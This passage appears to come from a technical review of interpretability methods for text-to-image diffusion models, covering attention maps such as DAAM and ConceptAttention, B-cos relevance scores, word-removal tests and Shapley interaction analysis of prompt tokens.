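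The gap in the controlled comparison is also much smaller than the one between the pretrained models. Part of the difference may come from CLIP's end marker. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) swapped the end markers' vectors in 3,000 pairs of prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 but kept the words' vectors in place. The images tended to follow the prompt that supplied the end markers. With the words of "A brown chair" and the end markers of "A blue bird", the model drew a brown bird. Yi and colleagues suggest that a colour in the words can survive because it need not conflict with the shape that the end markers impose early in denoising.

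The same holds for the models that failed. In the *Padding Tone* experiments, images that Stable Diffusion 2 made from the end marker alone had a CLIP score of 0.31 against the prompt, compared with 0.33 for images made from the full prompt. For Stable Diffusion XL, the scores were 0.30 and 0.34. Spingarn and colleagues filled the positions after the last word with vectors from an empty prompt. In a CLIP-based U-Net, this removes the summary of the whole prompt as well as the context in each word's vector. The U-Nets may have failed mainly because they lost the summary.

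Even that may not be the whole explanation. The images from the two U-Nets did not match their prompts at all and looked similarly distributed whatever the prompt. If context were the only thing missing, the average vector for "dog" should still have produced a dog fairly often. In the single-token test in *Follow the Flow*, SDXL-Turbo produced the right item in almost half of the cases, even though the test also replaced the end marker with an empty one, which the paper suggests made it less effective. However, the tokens in that test had real contextual embeddings rather than averages.

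An average can be an unfamiliar kind of input. Let v be a word's contextual embedding, which varies from sentence to sentence, and let m be its mean. Then

mean of |v|² = |m|² + mean of |v − m|²

The averaged vector m is therefore shorter than a typical embedding of the word, and the more the word's embedding varies with context, the shorter m is. It may also lie in a region where the encoder never places an embedding. A U-Net that has learned to process only the encoder's embeddings might respond to m's unusual length or location rather than to the missing context.

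Spingarn and colleagues checked how much the averaging matters, but only for FLUX.1. For ten prompts, they averaged over different numbers of unrelated sentences and saw no noticeable change in meaning. Taking the vector from a single unrelated sentence would be a good test for the U-Nets, since it would have the wrong context but still be an actual output of the encoder. If Stable Diffusion 2.1 then drew the right objects, that would mean averaging caused the earlier failure. Restoring the prompt's real end marker in a separate run would show how much of the failure came from losing the summary.

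### Using context without needing it

The findings of the two main studies can both be true, because a model can use information that it does not need. Wang and colleagues' T5 model takes a relation from the context stored in another word, while Spingarn and colleagues find that many transformers work nearly as well without stored context. Only removing the stored context would show whether a model needs it, since masking the neighbouring words or tracking which words the model reads would not reveal this.

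Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX can make up for some missing context through joint attention. The text positions attend to one another inside the image model, so its layers can redo some of the mixing that the text encoder normally does. The vector for "backpack" can take in information from "green", even if neither vector reflected the other word at the start. When Spingarn and colleagues gave FLUX.1 averaged vectors for "a photo of a green backpack left to a yellow suitcase", the attention to "green" was spread over the whole image at first and gradually settled on the backpack. This is consistent with the model rebuilding the context, but it doesn't show whether the connection forms among the text vectors or in the image patches.

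Cross-attention does not rule out such recovery either. The text vectors in a cross-attention model stay fixed, but the image patches can combine what they take from different words. The model with random vectors did this by marking an area with one head and filling it with another. It had to, because its input never contained context. Stable Diffusion 2.1 always had CLIP's context and end marker during training, so it had little need to learn to do the same. Its failure is therefore better evidence of what it learned than of what a model with cross-attention could learn.

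In a transformer with joint attention, a word's vector can be the same in two prompts when it leaves the encoder and differ a few layers later, so an explanation based only on the encoder's output may overstate how stable the word's contribution is. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, much of a word's content may reach the image through other tokens' vectors. Conceptor's pseudo-token comes last in "a photo of a ...", and the vector of the end marker after it also depends on the weighted sum. Changing a coefficient therefore changes both vectors, and one cannot tell from the resulting image which of them was responsible.

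That leaves open which position in the encoded prompt carries the span that "link" adds to the bridge. One could encode the decomposition with and without "link" and swap only the end markers, as Yi and colleagues did with whole prompts. If the span moved with the end marker, a map of the attention to the pseudo-token's own position would not show where the image model reads the span.

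## Do attention maps and relevance scores show what a word does?

Tang and colleagues developed DAAM to find which parts of an image each word influences most. It uses the attention weights that the U-Net already computes. They decided against perturbing the prompt because this causes the large image changes mentioned earlier, and against gradients because these would need a separate backward pass for every pixel across all the denoising steps. Much of the later work on attention maps builds on DAAM or proposes alternatives to it.

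### Adding up the attention

In each cross-attention layer, the weights that the image patches give to one text position k form a small map. The layers work at different resolutions, so DAAM enlarges every map to the size of the image and adds them up:

D_k(x, y) = Σ_t Σ_l Σ_h A_tlh,k(x, y)

Here t indexes the denoising steps, l the layers and h the attention heads, and A is the enlarged map. To turn the result into an outline, Tang and colleagues keep the pixels whose values are at least some fraction of the map's maximum, such as 0.4.

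One test compared DAAM's outlines of nouns with hand-traced outlines of the objects in 200 images from Stable Diffusion 2.0. Half of the prompts were ordinary captions, and half were captions with randomly swapped nouns. The measure was mIoU, the area two outlines share as a percentage of the total area they cover, averaged over the test pairs. For 80 common kinds of object in the ordinary captions, DAAM scored 64.8. The best segmentation model trained on those kinds scored 84.0, the best one without labelled training data scored 35.8, and marking the whole image scored 20.4. With swapped nouns, DAAM still scored 60.8.

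Many words, such as "running", have no clear outline in an image. For these, Tang and colleagues asked people to rate how well the highlighted area reflected the word, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). They started with 2,800 words from 14 parts of speech and dropped a word if any of its three raters found it too abstract, which left six parts of speech with enough ratings. Their average ratings ranged from 3.4 to 4.2, with nouns, verbs and adjectives close to "good" and numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". Tang and colleagues concede that the map for "quickly" might explain "running" just as well, and they claim only that the maps are plausible.

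Adding up the attention from every step hides when it moves. In *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, Xiao and Legrady (2026) kept DAAM's maps separate for each of 30 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The early maps are broad and change a lot between steps, while the late ones mostly refine a settled layout. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) uses early maps to predict whether an object will come out well. The object will probably come out badly if the attention to its word stays scattered or jumps around instead of quickly settling on a compact area. This could let users stop generating bad images early, and it would work even if the attention were only a symptom of the problem.

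### Broad adjectives and overlapping animals

In 1,000 captions, Tang and colleagues found that, on average, 78% of a noun's map lay inside its adjective's map, but only 62% of the adjective's map lay inside the noun's. One would expect the adjective's map to lie inside the noun's, since the blue of a blue teapot is on the teapot.

They then varied the adjective in "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", keeping the layout the same by forcing every version to use the cross-attention maps from the "rusty" prompt. The shed turned grey with "metallic" and wooden with "wooden". They conclude that the model entangles objects with their surroundings. The experiment also shows a limit of the maps, since all three adjectives had exactly the same attention map and the pictures still differed. The difference must have come from the value vectors, which DAAM leaves out.

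Similar nouns cause a different problem. In another 1,000 prompts of the form "a cake and a bus", the maps of unrelated nouns overlapped with an mIoU of 22.9, compared with 46.7 for nouns of the same kind, such as "giraffe" and "zebra". Both objects appeared in 61% of the images for unrelated pairs and 52% for similar ones. High overlap is a useful warning sign, because over 70% of images with low overlap were correct, compared with at most 36% of those with high overlap. But when both maps cover the only animal in the picture, they don't show which word produced it.

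### Selecting heads before averaging

DAAM gives every attention head the same weight, though some heads respond much more to certain kinds of words. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly each head responds to words for 34 concepts, such as animals and electronics. It then averages only the 30 of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 128 heads that are most relevant to animals. On 100 pictures of ten kinds of animal, this raised the mIoU from DAAM's 75.4 to 77.7. Averaging the 30 least relevant heads instead gave 61.7.

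The gain is small and depends on the number of heads. The score was 70.0 with 20 heads and 74.1 with 40, both below DAAM's score at the same threshold. Park and colleagues also chose the number of heads, 30, based on the same pictures they used for the comparison.

Their most interesting result comes from a single picture. Given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both the animal and the computer device. The heads for animals gave a map of "mouse" that covered only the animal, the heads for electronics gave one that covered only the device, and DAAM's map covered both. Selecting heads can therefore separate two senses of a word that a single map merges, which would help with the ambiguous words discussed earlier. Park and colleagues did not test whether switching off either group of heads would remove the corresponding mouse. *Seg4Diff* (2025) shows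 that heads in diffusion transformers also specialise, with individual heads attending to different parts of a word's area, most clearly in the ninth layer.

### Concepts that cannot affect the image

Mapping a word that is not in the prompt would require adding it, which would change the picture because a diffusion transformer revises the prompt's vectors in every layer. ConceptAttention, which Helbling and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, avoids this by using extra vectors.

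The user names some concepts, such as "cat" and "sky", and T5 turns each into a vector. These concept vectors pass through the transformer's layers alongside the prompt's vectors and use the same learned matrices. In each layer, they attend to the image patches and to one another. The patches and the prompt do not attend to them, so adding them does not change the image.

The method then compares concepts and patches after the attention operation, in what Helbling and colleagues call the output space. If o_x is the output at patch x and o_c the output for concept c, the score is

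s_c(x) = exp(o_x · o_c) / Σ_c′ exp(o_x · o_c′)

where the sum runs over all the listed concepts. The final map averages these scores over the last ten of the layers that keep separate weights for text and image. The table compares the maps with hand-labelled photographs from two standard collections, ImageNet-Segmentation and Pascal VOC. All scores are mIoU.

| Method | Image model | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one class per photo | Pascal VOC, all photos |
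|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Plain attention maps | FLUX | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | not tested |

The first two rows both use FLUX, so comparing them isolates the effect of the method, and the output space does clearly better. DAAM's scores don't isolate this effect because they come from other image models.

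A concept's map also depends on which other concepts the user lists. The scores at each patch sum to one, so adding a concept lowers the others' scores, and the concept vectors also influence one another through attention. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, listed all of Pascal VOC's classes at once. ConceptAttention then scored 64.5 on photographs with one class, whereas Helbling and colleagues had obtained 76.5 by listing one class and a few background terms. Averaging each concept's score over all possible subsets of the other concepts raised the result to 76.8. Listing more concepts doesn't change the photograph, so the drop comes entirely from the explanation method.

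### Where something appears and what caused it

These tests used real photographs, not images FLUX had generated. Helbling and colleagues added noise to each photograph and passed it through FLUX. ConceptAttention could find a dog in a photograph even though no prompt word had put it there. A good score shows that the model's vectors for "dog" match its vectors for the right patches. In generated images too, the concept vectors are designed to have no effect on the image, however accurate their maps are. Similarly, for U-Nets, *BiasMap* (2025) uses OVAM, a variant of DAAM that makes attention maps for concepts that were never in the prompt.

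Showing that a word caused something in a picture requires comparing the picture with the one the model would have made without the word. Segmentation tests don't make this comparison. In "a dog on a leash chasing a ball", the map for "dog" could match the animal's outline perfectly even if the leash and the ball would have been enough for the model to draw a dog without that word. Removal tests at least address what the model would have made without the word.

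Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, showed that a DAAM map can outline an object well even when the map is for a concept absent from the image. They used Stable Diffusion 2 to map photographs for both a concept that was present and one that was absent. Measured against the object's true outline, the maps scored an mIoU of 65.7 for the present concept and 59.5 for the absent one. Someone who asked about a cat in a photograph of a dog could easily get a convincing map of the dog.

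They explain this by the geometry of the text vectors. If a and b are the vectors for two concepts, each of length one, then

b = cos(θ) a + r

where θ is the angle between them and r is the part of b at right angles to a. If a map depends linearly on the text vector, the map for b contains cos(θ) times the map for a. Across the names of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average cosine was 0.59, so the shared part is usually large. For DAAM, linearity is only an approximation because of the softmax. The remedy that Bilgiç and colleagues propose, removing the directions a word shares with related concepts, lowered DAAM's score for wrong concepts by only 0.5 points. Shared directions may therefore explain only part of the problem.

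The strength of a map is more informative than its shape. DAAM scored 83 at telling present concepts from absent ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. But the usual way of drawing an outline sets the threshold relative to each map's maximum, which discards the map's strength and makes a faint map look as definite as a strong one.

The maps can still be useful. Baniecki and colleagues describe attention as a practical tool for locating concepts in diffusion transformers, but note growing evidence against treating it as an explanation. Xiao and Legrady also warn that their own maps may be taken by users as proof of causation.

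### A map for a position

Even for words that are in the prompt, a map shows attention to a position, and the vector there may contain information from several words. Suppose that the contextual embedding at position k is a sum of parts h_kj, where h_kj is what the text encoder took from word j. If a_k is the attention that a patch pays to position k, and V is the matrix that computes the value vectors, the total contribution of word j to the patch is

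Σ_k a_k V h_kj

This sum covers every position that holds information from word j, but DAAM's map for word j shows only the weight a_j. The map misses information that the encoder moved from word j to other positions, and it includes attention to information that the encoder moved into position j from other words. The relation word that could be masked without effect is an extreme case, because the image model took the relation from the vector of a shape word. A map for "above" would have shown attention to a position that hardly mattered, and a map for "square" would have mixed the shape with the arrangement.

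The weight a_j also does not reflect the size or direction of the value vector, so a position can receive a lot of attention and pass on very little. *RefAM* (2025) describes stop words, such as "the" and "of", as "attention magnets" in diffusion transformers, and adds extra ones to the prompt to absorb surplus attention. Treating attention as importance would rank these words far too high.

### A model built to be explained

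Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, changed the image model itself so that it would come with its own explanation. Around any given input x, one can write the output of a neural network as

f(x) = W(x) x + b(x)

where the matrix W(x) and the bias b(x) both depend on the input. The bias is a problem for explanations because it belongs to no part of the input. B-cos networks remove it by replacing each ordinary unit with

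|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) ŵ · x

where w is the unit's weight vector, ŵ is the same vector scaled to length one, and B is a number greater than 1. The unit responds strongly only when its weights point in nearly the same direction as the input. A stack of such units has no bias, so f(x) = W(x)x holds exactly, however many layers there are. One can then split the output into one contribution per token.

Bernold and colleagues rebuilt the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1 in this way. They also removed the text encoder's layers, and gave the image model CLIP's input embeddings with a signal for position. The model cannot attend to the start marker, the end marker or the padding. A token's contribution therefore really belongs to that token, which solves the problem of positions that hold several words. The relevance score is the token's contribution, summed over all pixels and channels, as a share of the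 total for all tokens:

S_i = |Σ W(x)_i x_i| / Σ_j |Σ W(x)_j x_j|

This sum could in principle miss a word's effect on colour, because the model represents each pixel by six numbers that always add up to three: its red, green and blue values, and one minus each of these. A token that made a pixel redder by raising the red value and lowering its complement equally would add nothing to the sum, so its relevance could be zero.

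The summary is also not quite exact in practice. The noisy image and the denoising step are also inputs, so they act as biases when one explains the output by the text alone, and the calculations between steps add more biases. Bernold and colleagues reconstructed the picture for "a penguin with green hat" from W(x)x, and it was noticeably too dark. After they rescaled it, the mean squared error was 0.0045, a typical error of about 7% of the brightness range. They report this figure for one sample.

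### What "flamingo" and "fluffy" show

"Flamingo" had an average relevance of 27.8% across the training captions and "cat" 15.6%, compared with 3.0% for "a" and 1.3% for "stock", which usually describes a photograph's licence. The pattern is mostly sensible, though a hyphen (5.3%) scored above "white" (4.9%). Because the scores in a prompt add up to 100%, a word that tends to appear in short captions will also have a higher average.

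Bernold and colleagues changed single words in prompts while keeping the seed fixed. Replacing "flamingo", which had high relevance, with "pizza" changed the picture completely. Replacing "small" with "big" changed some colours but not the structure. "Fluffy" had extremely low relevance in many of the images, which suggests that the model made little use of it. Low relevance can also indicate that the model failed to draw something in the prompt. When it failed to draw a shark, "shark" had a relevance of only 0.18%.

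High scores are harder to interpret. One of the flamingo pictures had a purple, cloud-like shape in a corner, and Bernold and colleagues suggest that the model may associate "flamingo" with purple. They warn that a high relevance score does not mean the model understands a concept correctly. The score would be just as high if the word had produced the cloud instead of the bird.

### Exact for one prompt

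Even an exact summary would apply only to the prompt it came from, because W(x) depends on the whole input. Removing a token also changes the matrix, so the new output is W(x′)x′, not the old output minus that token's contribution.

In the earlier example f(x, y) = xy, one exact summary uses the weights y/2 and x/2, so each input contributes half of the output. But setting either input to zero removes the whole output. If y grows from 1 to 10, x's contribution also grows tenfold, although x has not changed. Another exact summary uses the weights y and 0, and gives x all the credit. Exactness alone therefore doesn't determine how to divide the output. In a B-cos model, the architecture settles this by a convention that treats the attention weights as part of W(x), so a word that affects the output only by redirecting attention to other words gets no credit.

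The 27.8% for "flamingo" is thus an average over many prompts, each with its own matrix. It doesn't predict what the word would contribute to a new prompt, let alone to a weighted sum like Conceptor's. One would have to run the model on each new input and recompute the score.

### The cost in image quality

The model with the readable scores makes pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels. Bernold and colleagues trained it on 100,000 images of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins, and they acknowledge "reduced generative performance". Some of the reduction may be due to the small scale of the training, which took about three days on a single graphics card.

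The design also seems to lower picture quality. A version that kept CLIP's full text encoder and predicted the noise, as Stable Diffusion does, made clearly better pictures from the same data. But its explanations were much worse. The end marker had a higher relevance than the words of the prompt, and the 70 padding positions together accounted for about 45% of the relevance. The reconstruction looked like noise, and when Bernold and colleagues added the starting noise back in, a penguin's orange beak appeared bright blue. Neither version's scores can be applied to the original Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has different weights and may use the same words differently.

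## Can removal tests and Shapley values capture interactions between words?

To see what picture a model would have made without a given word, one has to remove the word and run the model again.

Let v(S) be a score of the images that the model makes from a set S of tokens. For the decomposition of "bridge", v could be the share of images, over many seeds, in which a solid span is visible. The following numbers are invented, and "rest" means all the elements except "link":

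v(nothing) = 0, v(link) = 0, v(rest) = 0.6, v(all) = 0.9

The solo effect of "link" is 0, since the token alone never gives a span. Its removal effect is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members, is the average of the two, 0.15. The rest adds 0.6 on its own and 0.9 when "link" is already there, so its Shapley value is 0.75. The two values add up to 0.9, the whole score. The interaction is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting both solo effects:

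v(all) − v(link) − v(rest) + v(nothing) = 0.9 − 0 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.3

The Shapley method splits this 0.3 equally between "link" and the rest. "Link" therefore gets a score of 0.15, although there is no situation in which it adds 0.15. Other sets of numbers lead to exactly the same scores:

| v(link) | v(rest) | v(all) | Removal effect of "link" | Shapley value of "link" | Shapley value of the rest | Interaction |
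|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.3 |

In the first row, "link" helps only when the rest is present. In the second, it adds the same amount with or without the rest. In the third, it can produce a span by itself but adds nothing when the rest is present. Deleting "link" would remove a third of the spans in the first case and none in the last, and someone who knew only the scores 0.15 and 0.75 could not predict which would happen.

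### More than two tokens

With n tokens, the Shapley value of token i is

φ_i = Σ_T [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)] / (n · C(n−1, |T|))

The sum runs over all sets T that do not contain i, and C(n−1, |T|) is the number of those sets with the same size as T. Each size therefore gets a total weight of 1/n. With 50 elements, the solo effect and the removal effect each get 1/50 of the weight in the Shapley value. The other 48/50 goes to partial decompositions that people would not normally put in a prompt.

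For a pair of tokens, one first computes the interaction in the presence of a set T that contains neither:

Δ_ij(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The Shapley interaction index then averages this over all such sets:

I_ij = Σ_T Δ_ij(T) / ((n−1) · C(n−2, |T|))

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) treats both formulas as cases of a more general one that covers groups of any size. A positive index means that two tokens have more effect together than separately, and a negative index means that their effects overlap. Because the index is an average over contexts, it can be zero even if two tokens reinforce each other in half of the contexts and interfere with each other in the other half.

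The result also depends on what counts as one token. Suppose the rest of "bridge" consists of two tokens and both are needed for a span. The Shapley value of "link" is then 0.1 instead of 0.15. If either of the two tokens is enough, the value is 0.2. Since tokenizers split some words and not others, a word's score could change for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

Most word-level methods for image models still give one number per word. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026), for example, perturbs the words of an instruction to the image editor Instruct-Pix2Pix and displays the resulting weights as a heat map. Lin and colleagues went a step further with the prompt about the chief executive. Their score of level r is

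Σ_S [P(S) − P(S ∪ {i})] / C(k−1, |S|)

Here k is the number of words, S is a set of at most r − 1 other replaced words, and P is the resulting share of images in the group of interest. At level 1, the score is an ordinary removal effect. At level 2, it also includes the average effect of replacing the word after one other word has already been replaced, which is why "ceo" and "company" score above zero. With seven words, level 2 takes 29 versions of the prompt, compared with 8 for level 1. But each word still gets a single score, so the score for "ceo" doesn't show which other word had masked its effect.

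### Synergy and redundancy

Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, measured joint effects in Stable Diffusion 2.1 for two phrases at a time. They start with the information a phrase provides about the image, which they estimate from how much the phrase changes the model's noise prediction. They then split the information from two phrases into four parts:

i(1, 2) = redundancy + unique(1) + unique(2) + synergy

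Redundancy is what both phrases provide, and synergy is what only the combination provides. Each phrase alone provides its unique part plus the redundancy. Subtracting the two separate amounts from the joint one gives

i(1, 2) − i(1) − i(2) = synergy − redundancy

The left side has the same form as the interaction in the "link" example. An interaction of zero could therefore mean either that two words are unrelated or that a large synergy and a large redundancy cancel out.

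In "he swung a baseball bat", "bat" had high synergy with "baseball" and low synergy with "he" and "swung". When the model drew the animal for "mole" despite the word "coworker", the synergy between the two words was low. In another prompt, "mouse" was largely redundant next to "laptop". Deleting "mouse" barely changed the picture, while deleting "laptop" changed it drastically. DAAM's attention map for "mouse" was still strong, so a reader relying on it would have wrongly expected deleting the word to have a large effect.

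The division between redundancy and the rest is less solid than these examples suggest, because the formula for redundancy includes the probability that the language model BERT assigns to each phrase. If a_k is the negative logarithm of that probability and i_k the information from phrase k,

redundancy = min(a_1, a_2) − min(a_1 − i_1, a_2 − i_2)

If phrase 1 is so common that both minima fall on it, the redundancy equals i_1, so everything phrase 1 provides counts as redundant, whatever phrase 2 is about. This affects comparisons such as the one between the redundancy of "doctor" with "male" (0.871) and with "female" (0.090). The gap fits the removal tests on the doctor prompt, but some of it could come from BERT's estimates of how common the two words are.

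### The cost of looking at every pair

Computing an exact Shapley value requires evaluating v on all 2^n sets. For Conceptor's 50 elements, that is about 10^15 sets, each of which needs its own generated images.

Pairs are more manageable, since 50 elements form 50 · 49 / 2 = 1,225 of them. Measuring each pair's interaction only inside the full decomposition requires the full sum, the 50 sums with one element missing and the 1,225 sums with two missing. With 100 seeds each, that is 127,600 images, or about 35 hours at one image per second. Doing the same for all 188 concepts in Conceptor's evaluation would take about nine months.

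Interaction estimates are also noisy. Each combines four measured shares, and with 100 independent seeds per share, its standard error can be as high as 0.1. At that level of error, an interaction of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from noise, though one of 0.3 would stand out. Even if none of 1,225 pairs interacted, about 61 would appear statistically significant at the 5% level.

Several recent methods save computation by assuming that only a few interactions matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) hides random subsets of a language model's input and uses a sparse Fourier transform to find the important combinations among as many as 1,000 inputs. With 100 inputs and combinations of up to five, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needed about a tenth as many runs for equally faithful explanations. It uses the fact that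 when a large combination matters, the smaller ones inside it usually matter too. Decision trees learn this kind of pattern well, so *ProxySPEX* fits trees to the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. It used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs, where n is the number of inputs, or about 560 to 2,260 runs for 50 inputs.

Words in an image prompt may not interact in a way that suits these methods. Both express v as a sum of Fourier terms, and the "link" example needs all four (0.375, −0.375, −0.075 and 0.075). The Möbius form, a sum of "and" terms, needs only two: 0.6 if the rest is present, plus 0.3 if "link" and the rest are both present. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) points out that when an effect requires d inputs together, the Fourier form needs 2^d terms where the Möbius form needs one. If words mostly require each other to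 have an effect, the Fourier form may be much less sparse than these methods assume.

Thies and colleagues also fit trees, but their method, ProxySHAP, calculates the interactions exactly from the trees' leaves and can then correct for the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than earlier methods, with both small and large numbers of runs. In one test, close in size to a Conceptor decomposition, ProxySHAP explained CLIP's scores for 200 image-caption pairs, with 60 to 72 inputs each and between 1,000 and 100,000 runs. The correction did not help there and made the calculation about ten times slower. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs.

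The papers on SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP report no tests on the prompt of an image generator. *VerifyPrompt* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines Shapley values and pairwise interactions for the tokens of an image prompt, with a CLIP score as v. Other work on image generators divides the credit among things other than tokens. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) uses trees to estimate Shapley values for the people who contributed training data to Stable Diffusion and FLUX, and *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) divides the credit among the units of a network that generates faces.

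ProxySHAP seems applicable to a prompt or a decomposition. The main difference is that an image generator gives a new result for each seed, so the trees would have to learn from noisy values. Using a different seed for each set of tokens might be more efficient than repeating every set 100 times, because the fit would average out some of the noise.

### What counts as removing a word

Deleting a word from a prompt also shifts every later word one position earlier. Replacing it with a padding token preserves the positions but not the grammar. Replacing it with a similar word, such as "nurse" for "doctor", preserves both, but the new word has its own effect on the image. A removal score therefore measures a word's effect relative to whatever takes its place, and can change with the replacement.

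When one element of a decomposition is deleted, Conceptor's rescaling increases the coefficients of the others. In an extreme case, if "link" supplied half of the squared length and was at right angles to the rest, deleting it would raise every other coefficient by 41%. The picture might then change because the other elements had become stronger.

One can also remove a word after the text encoder by replacing its vector with padding, as *Follow the Flow* does, but this tests only what the image model takes from that position. This method can't remove a single element of a pseudo-token, because the encoder receives only the sum of the elements.

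The number of seeds also matters. Bernold and colleagues warn that denoising is so unstable that, even with a fixed seed, the changes in the image have no clear relationship to the tokens' relevance. A single pair of images is therefore weak evidence, and small effects are uncertain even with many images. The shares in the doctor table are all multiples of 1/75, which would fit 75 images per row. If so, the standard error of the 0.04 for "at" is about 0.06, and even the 0.107 for "respected" is less than two standard errors from zero.

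The image score determines which effects one can find. CLIP similarity between whole images, which Conceptor uses in its one-by-one removal, reacts to any change and doesn't show whether the span is what changed. A question such as "Is there a solid span?" is more specific, but the answer depends on the judge. CLIP also has its own interactions between words and image regions, which *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) maps, so some of the interaction measured with a CLIP score could come from CLIP itself.

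Whether two tokens interact can depend on the scale. Suppose a span appears in 10% of images without two tokens, in 30% with either one and in 90% with both. In percentage points, the interaction is 90 − 30 − 30 + 10 = 40. On a logarithmic scale it is zero, because each token triples the share whether or not the other is present. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who claims that two words interact should specify the scale.

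When two tokens can replace each other, as "ostrich" and "giraffe" might in Conceptor's decomposition of "camel", the results of removing tokens one by one depend on the order of removal. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over every order, and gives each token half the credit. But a tie is little help to someone who wants to rank the tokens. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features overlap like this, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof concerns equally good models that rank the features differently. Similarly, two runs of Conceptor can give different lists of tokens that reconstruct the images about equally well.

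### When the word is removed

These tests remove a word for the whole generation. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) instead changed the prompt partway through. They might start with "a realistic photo of a person", switch to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step, and ask a vision-language model whether the person in the finished image was old. Repeating this for each switching step gives a curve of the probability that the new word still takes effect. They drew these curves for about 800 combinations of concept and context across five image models. They used 100 seeds because, in a trial with 1,000, the curves hardly became more stable beyond 100.

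Words for style, weather, season and colour had to enter early in denoising. Words for age and gender could still enter around the middle, and those for accessories even later. For accessories, the chance of success fell to 50% with 53% of the denoising time left in Stable Diffusion 3.5, 46% in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 41% in Stable Diffusion XL. Part of the difference between models may come from their schedules, because the same fraction of time left corresponds to a different amount of noise in each.

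The deadline also depends on the other words in the prompt. In general, a concept that was unusual for its setting had to be introduced earlier. A baby could be added later to a playground than to a bus stop, while the reverse was true of a teenager. Medical scrubs could be added later in a hospital than on a street. A test at a single step could miss this interaction between words, because at an early step "baby" might succeed equally often at the playground and the bus stop, and only a later switch would show the difference.

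Sammani and colleagues also introduced two concepts at once. "Coat" and "snowy" behaved nearly as they did separately, but "female" and "sketch" could both be introduced later when paired than when introduced alone.

When researchers removed a concept from the prompt partway through generation, removal stopped working considerably earlier than insertion did. They suggest that the first steps commit the model to the concept. If the bridge's span takes shape in those steps, deleting "link" halfway through would change nothing, even if deleting it from the start removed many of the spans.

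The insertion curves cover only selected images. Sammani and colleagues discarded seeds that produced the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it, such as a mountain in a landscape. Where too few seeds remained, they also steered the starting prompt away from the concept. These steps make the effect of the added word easier to see but exclude cases in which the word would have been redundant.

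### The impossibility theorems

Even a perfectly estimated Shapley value may not be enough to predict what happens when an input changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for all methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. In a linear method, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP, the usual form of Shapley values in machine learning, has both properties.

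Their argument goes as follows. Pick any behaviour for the model near the current input, for instance that the output rises as one feature increases. Pick any score for that feature. A sufficiently flexible class of models then contains one with exactly this behaviour and exactly this score. It also contains one with the same score whose output falls. The two models differ from what one would expect only far from the current input, where the baseline lies, and the score mixes this distant behaviour with the local behaviour that the user cares about. A test based on the score alone therefore satisfies

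specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rate at which the test detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the rate at which it reports no behaviour when there is none. Flipping a coin without examining the model does just as well.

The theorems assume that a feature can take more than a few values, so they don't directly cover a word that is either present or absent. They are closer to describing a Conceptor coefficient, which one can adjust gradually. But the table at the start of this section shows a simple version of the problem with words. With two players, the Shapley value φ is the average of the solo effect and the removal effect r. The same φ can occur with any r if the solo effect is 2φ − r, as long as the resulting scores are possible. So we can't tell from the Shapley value of "link", 0.15, whether removing the word would matter.

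The result also describes the worst case over many possible models, so Shapley values could be more reliable for a particular image model. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether they were more reliable in practice, using neural networks trained on eight ordinary datasets. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all tests. Simpler local methods, such as gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. These networks were mostly classifiers, so the experiments don't show how often Shapley values would mislead someone about an image generator.

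Despite the theorems, attribution works for linear models, and a gradient correctly describes a small enough change. One can also run the model on the changes of interest. This can take many runs for continuous features. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, checking ten pixels reliably takes about 20,000 runs. Testing a word that is only present or absent takes far fewer, since there are just two inputs to compare for each seed.

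### Testing one claimed effect

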